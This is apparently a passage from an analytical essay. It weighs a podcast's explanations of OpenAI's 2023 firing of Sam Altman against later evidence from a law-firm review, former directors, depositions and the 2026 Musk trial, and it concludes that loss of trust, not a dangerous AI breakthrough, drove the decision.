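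The safety explanation is that the board dismissed Altman because it feared that OpenAI was developing dangerous AI too fast. Its main rival, the candour explanation, is that the directors could no longer believe or rely on what Altman told them. Kaput's summary contains elements of both, but when he described the whole affair in one sentence, he mentioned only safety. In the summary, he said that several directors had long worried that OpenAI was moving too fast, and that they had become increasingly concerned that Altman was not sharing all his plans, including a possible chip venture with Middle Eastern investors.

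The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, the full text of the Times report, gives Kaput some support. Drawing on interviews with more than 25 people, the reporters described the firing as the culmination of years of tension between people who feared AI's power and people who saw a chance of profit and prestige. They wrote that the three independent directors shared a concern about AI surpassing human intelligence, and that some board members thought ChatGPT's success was at odds with building safe AI. Sutskever had come to fear that the technology could wipe out humanity.

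The Times also reported the exchange behind a line from the employees' letter that had struck Roetzer in the first episode. After the firing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. Toner replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

The reporters' account of the decision itself was mostly about trust. The four directors "believed Altman had been dishonest", and they told OpenAI's executives that he had lied to the board but said they could not elaborate for legal reasons. Sutskever thought Altman was disparaging the board to executives, and he resented that Altman had promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level. The directors understood Sutskever to be threatening to resign, which his lawyer denied.

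The most specific allegation concerned a paper that Toner co-wrote in October. It praised Anthropic for delaying a product and contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused elsewhere. Altman complained to her that the paper could cause problems. He then called other directors and, according to people who knew about the conversations, told them that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley told her colleagues that this was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said Altman remembered the conversations very differently. Some directors concluded that he was trying to set them against one another and, according to the Times, they then decided to act.

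Kaput mentioned none of this. Toner's paper was about safety, but the directors' complaint was about what Altman had said to them afterwards, and directors of any company could make a similar complaint. The two explanations overlap, because directors who believe that AI is dangerous have more reason than most to insist on a chief executive they can trust. The Times' evidence suggests that the directors cared so much about supervising Altman because of safety, but removed him because of his alleged dishonesty. Toner gave a similar explanation when she left the board, writing that the decision was about the directors' ability to supervise the company, and that they "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

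"Broadly correct" also overstates how well the podcast's own theories held up. Two weeks earlier, Kaput had written that a "huge, scary AI discovery" might be behind the firing. The Times report does not mention Q*, a breakthrough or a warning letter from researchers. According to the report, employees complained to the board about Altman's behaviour. Kaput did not mention Q* in the segment either, so listeners heard that the hosts had been right, but not that the report did not support their most dramatic theory.

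Roetzer agreed that the report summarised what the two of them had "sort of assumed", but he was less sure that the matter was closed. He called it chapter one and expected more information in 2024. He had been listening to an hour-long interview in which Altman talked to the comedian Trevor Noah about losing his job, and he wasn't convinced that Altman knew why he had been fired. Noah had urged Altman to remember the feeling, since Altman's technology would take other people's jobs, and Roetzer thought this might matter more than the reasons for the firing. He no longer expected a smoking gun or a "grand conspiracy". He said the theories would probably be more interesting than the truth, which might be "more of a human story".

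## 2024 to 2026: former directors, the outside review and court evidence

Roetzer had expected more information about the firing in 2024, and OpenAI released some on 8 March. In Marketing AI Institute's *The AI Show Episode 86*, recorded on 4 March, he was still using his theory from November. Musk had just sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of breaking a promise to develop AI for humanity rather than for profit. Kaput asked how seriously to take a lawsuit from such a controversial man. Roetzer thought the lawsuit was mostly for show, but told listeners they would understand it better if they went back to *The Marketing AI Show Episode 73*, his solo account of the firing.

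He then repeated much of that account, including Altman's APEC remark, again leaving out the words "Four times now". He said of the remark, "we kind of thought maybe this is part of why he got fired". He added that Musk certainly thought OpenAI had made a breakthrough towards AGI. But Musk's complaint was about GPT-4, which Musk called a form of AGI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so it can't have been the discovery that Altman described eight months later.

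### The WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review that Altman had promised on his return. A special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the firm on 8 December 2023, and its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. According to the summary OpenAI published, they found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to his firing.

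They also found that the directors had not acted because of worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe or secure. Nor had the directors acted over the pace at which the company was developing AI, its finances or what it had told investors and customers. The finding about pace contradicts the core of the safety explanation, which Kaput had endorsed in December.

WilmerHale found that the board's 17 November announcement about Altman's lack of candour had accurately described the directors' reasons. That finding does not establish whether they were right about Altman, and the summary of the review, like the announcement, gives no examples of a lack of candour. The lawyers criticised the directors for acting in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. They concluded that the board had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

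OpenAI did not publish the full report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The committee also belonged to a board that existed because of the deal to bring Altman back, and a company that sells AI has good reason to welcome a finding that safety wasn't the problem. But Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who had lost their seats, described the dispute in similar terms. In a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Their account helps support the finding because they had every reason to contradict OpenAI, yet they complained about how Altman treated the board rather than about a dangerous model.

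Two weeks after the review, in Marketing AI Institute's *The AI Show Episode 89*, the hosts discussed Altman's long interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Kaput asked what had stood out, and Roetzer began with the firing's effect on Altman. Altman had called it "shockingly painful" and said it had made him less trusting, which Roetzer found sad.

Roetzer thought the key question in the affair was what Sutskever had seen, and Fridman had also asked Altman something close to that. Altman replied that neither Sutskever nor anyone else at OpenAI had seen AGI. Roetzer relayed this and moved on to Musk. Altman had an obvious interest in denying it, and a discovery well short of AGI could still worry a director. But Altman also told Fridman that OpenAI had not yet "cracked the code" on better reasoning, which Q* was supposed to have made possible. Roetzer thought the exchange about Q* might be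 the most interesting part of the interview, though mainly for what it suggested about future models.

### Episode 101: Toner's charges

Toner gave a much fuller account on 28 May 2024, in an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that for years Altman had made the board's job very difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said the directors found out on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. She and McCauley had just argued in The Economist that governments needed to regulate AI companies because OpenAI had shown that the companies could not regulate themselves.

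OpenAI responded to the interview with a statement from Taylor, the new chairman. PYMNTS reported that he cited WilmerHale's finding that safety and the pace of development were not behind the decision. This hardly answers Toner's accusation that Altman had lied. WilmerHale had also found a loss of trust, which is what she was describing.

Kaput relayed Toner's charges accurately in Marketing AI Institute's *The AI Show Episode 101*, recorded on 3 June. Besides the lying and the launch of ChatGPT, he mentioned her charges that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invests in young AI companies, and had misled the directors about the company's formal safety processes. Kaput also read out her explanation of the decision. She said Altman could always offer an innocent explanation for any single incident, but after years of this the four directors who dismissed him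 "just couldn't believe things Sam was telling us".

That is the candour explanation, given by someone who had voted for the firing. Kaput didn't compare it with his "broadly correct" verdict six months earlier. His first question to Roetzer was about OpenAI's next model and its new Safety and Security Committee.

Roetzer brought up Toner himself, warning that "we have no idea" what had happened between Altman and the board. When he first saw the clip of her charge about ChatGPT, he thought it explained the firing, but he changed his mind when he remembered how little OpenAI had expected of the product. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which the directors already knew about, and he recalled Brockman saying that the company expected about 5,000 downloads. Roetzer reasoned that the staff considered it a research project and may have seen no reason to tell the board. Altman had said much the same in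 an interview the previous week but had declined to discuss Toner's other charges. Roetzer said Altman might have been taking the high road or trying not to incriminate himself. He also thought the episode showed how little OpenAI's leaders had respected the old board.

This is a fair answer to Toner's charge about ChatGPT. Roetzer had checked his first reaction against what people knew in 2022, before ChatGPT was famous, which he had not done with Altman's APEC remark. But Toner offered the launch as one example of a habit, and a good explanation of it does not address her other examples.

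### The ambitious dealmaker

Roetzer's broader explanation started with OpenAI's founding in 2015, when the founders had no product in mind. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years later. He thought that by November 2023 Altman had come to regret OpenAI's structure and was probably doing everything he could to speed up research, products and revenue within it.

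On air, Roetzer read parts of a Wall Street Journal article he had found that morning about Altman's private investments. Altman owned 7.6% of the discussion site Reddit, whose shares had jumped when it announced a partnership with OpenAI. Roetzer added that Altman held 15% of Humane, a maker of wearable AI devices that used OpenAI's technology. According to the Journal, some of the directors who removed Altman felt he had told them too little about his holdings for them to work out how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals.

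Roetzer concluded that Altman was "wildly ambitious", a shrewd investor and an aggressive dealmaker, and so was bound to clash with a conservative board designed in many ways to limit growth in favour of safety. He said this was not "in any way absolving him", since Altman might have done what the former directors claimed, "but it's who he is".

One part of the Journal's account is in dispute. Roetzer read out that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran until 2019, had asked Altman to resign after partners complained that he put his own projects first. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham has denied that Altman was fired. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* summarises Graham's account, in which Altman had to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI. Altman was trying to do two jobs in both accounts, but only the Journal's suggests misconduct.

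More importantly, ambition doesn't explain Toner's other charges. An ambitious investor can still tell his directors what he owns. OpenAI had rules about directors' financial interests, and the board could not apply them to Altman without knowing what his interests were. This applies to the startup fund even if he never made money from it. The Journal's evidence fits Toner's account better than Roetzer's. Roetzer used it to describe a difference in temperament, but the directors it describes were complaining that information had been kept from them.

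Roetzer did not discuss the charge about safety processes, which has even less to do with dealmaking. It may be the most serious of the four, since directors who get false information about safety checks can't tell whether the checks work. Roetzer also made the board sound more hostile to business than it was, given Shear's statement that the board supported selling OpenAI's models.

### "No choice but to trust these companies"

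Kaput then asked how confident they could be, given these details, that OpenAI would bring in the next wave of powerful AI safely. This was a better question than his first because it connected Altman's honesty with safety, which Roetzer's explanation had kept apart. Roetzer said he had no idea and would put himself somewhere in the middle if he had to give a percentage, but "we have no choice but to trust these companies right now". He said only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk's xAI had the resources to build the most advanced models, and they would race each other "until someone steps in and stops it". The producers used a version of this answer to open the episode.

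In November 2023 Roetzer had predicted that OpenAI was finished. Seven months later he assumed it would survive and doubted that anyone could restrain it. He expected that after the new safety committee, on which Altman sat, Altman would be less limited and would put growth ahead of everything else.

Roetzer's answer is too fatalistic. He made an exception for government intervention but did not discuss whether it would work, even though Toner and McCauley had just proposed it and Kaput had told listeners so a few minutes earlier.

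### Sutskever's deposition

Musk dropped his first lawsuit and filed another later in 2024. The second suit gave the public its first sworn testimony from the people involved. In November 2025 the hosts discussed Sutskever's deposition, his questioning under oath before the trial. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces it in plain text.

Before the firing, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo about Altman. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. When a lawyer later asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination". He testified that the independent directors had asked him for the memo, most likely through D'Angelo, and that he sent it only to them. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

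Sutskever's memo is stronger evidence than anything the directors said later, because he wrote it before he knew how the firing would turn out. It also counts against the breakthrough theory in Kaput's November 2023 article, because Sutskever began his case to the directors with allegations of lying and mismanagement.

Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, so her later testimony against Altman can't count as fully independent confirmation of it. Toner also disputed part of Sutskever's deposition. He had testified that she proposed a merger with Anthropic after the firing and that the other directors supported it more than he did. She replied publicly that she had not arranged the call with Anthropic and had never intended a merger. They disagree about events after the firing, so the dispute casts doubt on Sutskever's memory more than on the memo.

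On The Artificial Intelligence Show, Kaput summarised the merger talks and the memo, and asked why people were talking about them. Roetzer thought it was mainly because the testimony was now on the record. He had found little in it that was not already in Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, apart from the existence of a similar memo by Sutskever about Brockman. He read long passages aloud and compared the affair to *The Social Network*, the film about the founding of Facebook. Neither man returned to whether safety had been the cause.

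Kaput evidently wrote *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, Marketing AI Institute's article about the episode, since the writer describes talking to Roetzer on it. He called the memo "damning" and wrote that the conflict was "far more intense than previously known", although Roetzer had just told him that most of it was in Hao's book.

### The six concerns and the New Yorker article

In January 2026 the court released thousands of pages of evidence. Kaput reported on The Artificial Intelligence Show that, according to depositions, board members had cited six main concerns about Altman before the firing. They included misrepresentations about safety reviews and the release of a test model in India without oversight. (The automatic transcript reads "safety, board reviews", probably a mistake for "safety board reviews".) These details made Toner's charge about safety processes more specific. But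 Kaput asked Roetzer to explain the lawsuit through Musk's recent outbursts, and Roetzer discussed Musk, Brockman's private diary and the damages without taking up the six concerns.

Kaput also said that Sutskever held about $4 billion in OpenAI shares at the time of the firing. That makes his criticism of Altman more believable, because he stood to lose a fortune if it damaged the company. A commenter on the deposition was surprised that Sutskever did not know who was paying his lawyers but assumed OpenAI was.

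Three months later the New Yorker published a long article on Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than a hundred interviews and on internal documents. Kaput said on The Artificial Intelligence Show that the reporters argued Altman had repeatedly chosen to give safety commitments a lower priority, and that a former director had called him "unconstrained by truth". He covered the article alongside many other items of OpenAI news, including a petrol bomb attack on Altman's home.

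Roetzer discussed the blog post Altman wrote afterwards, in which Altman said he was "not proud of handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board". Roetzer thought Altman was probably acknowledging some of what the New Yorker had reported. Altman admitted to behaving badly in the conflict but did not say he had lied. Kaput mentioned that Altman had also blamed his aversion to conflict (the transcript has "diversion") for causing pain at OpenAI. That suggests a more charitable reading of the complaints about him, since a manager who dislikes conflict may tell each person what they want to hear. The hosts did not connect either statement with the reasons for the firing, and Roetzer went on to argue that the AI industry needed a better public relations campaign.

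### The trial

The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and Taylor were among the witnesses, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The dispute was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, but the lawyers also questioned witnesses about the firing.

The hosts returned to the firing at length on The Artificial Intelligence Show on 9 May. Kaput reported Murati's testimony, which the jury had seen on video. She said Altman created chaos by telling one person one thing and another person the opposite. She also said he had lied to her by claiming that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release.

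This testimony makes it harder to separate the safety and candour explanations because, if Murati is right, Altman was dishonest about a safety check. Her account can still fit WilmerHale's finding, since directors may not particularly fear a product but still be unable to trust what their chief executive tells them about how the company tested it. It also offers some support for a weaker version of what Kaput said in 2023, that safety was why honesty mattered so much. Kaput didn't make that argument, and instead asked Roetzer what had stood out most.

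Roetzer's answer was the closest he came to a new conclusion about the firing. He was following posts by Mike Isaac, a New York Times reporter in the courtroom. Murati had testified that Altman was "not always" truthful with her, that he undermined her and that he set executives against one another. Roetzer pointed out that the press had reported all this in 2023 and OpenAI had denied it, but the evidence now matched the reports. He did not mention Q* or the remark at APEC.

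He was most interested in Murati's part. At the board's request she had written a long memo about Altman's management, but when the directors dismissed him, their lawyers had advised them not to tell her why. She began to suspect a crime or a threat to national security. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also said Murati was "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been "a significant factor" in the firing.

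Roetzer took this to mean that "Mira was the reason we were doing this". That goes further than Toner's "significant factor", and Sutskever had also written his own memo. Roetzer read out text messages from Sunday 19 November in which Murati told Altman that the outlook was "directionally very bad" and that the directors had explained to her why they thought he couldn't be chief executive. The next day she signed the letter demanding his return, apparently knowing at least some of their case by then.

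Sutskever's trial testimony also makes a sudden breakthrough less likely as the cause of the crisis. He testified that he had spent about a year compiling notes on Altman's honesty, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman Under Fire in Elon Musk OpenAI Trial*. If that is accurate, he started long before the discovery that Altman described at APEC.

The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The trial did not settle whether Altman had lied to his directors. On The Artificial Intelligence Show, recorded on 22 May, Kaput explained the time limit and relayed Musk's complaint that the court had never ruled on the merits. Roetzer called the trial a soap opera that had exposed things nobody involved wanted exposed. He spent most of his answer on the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic was going to pay Musk's company SpaceX for computing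 power, and did not return to the firing.
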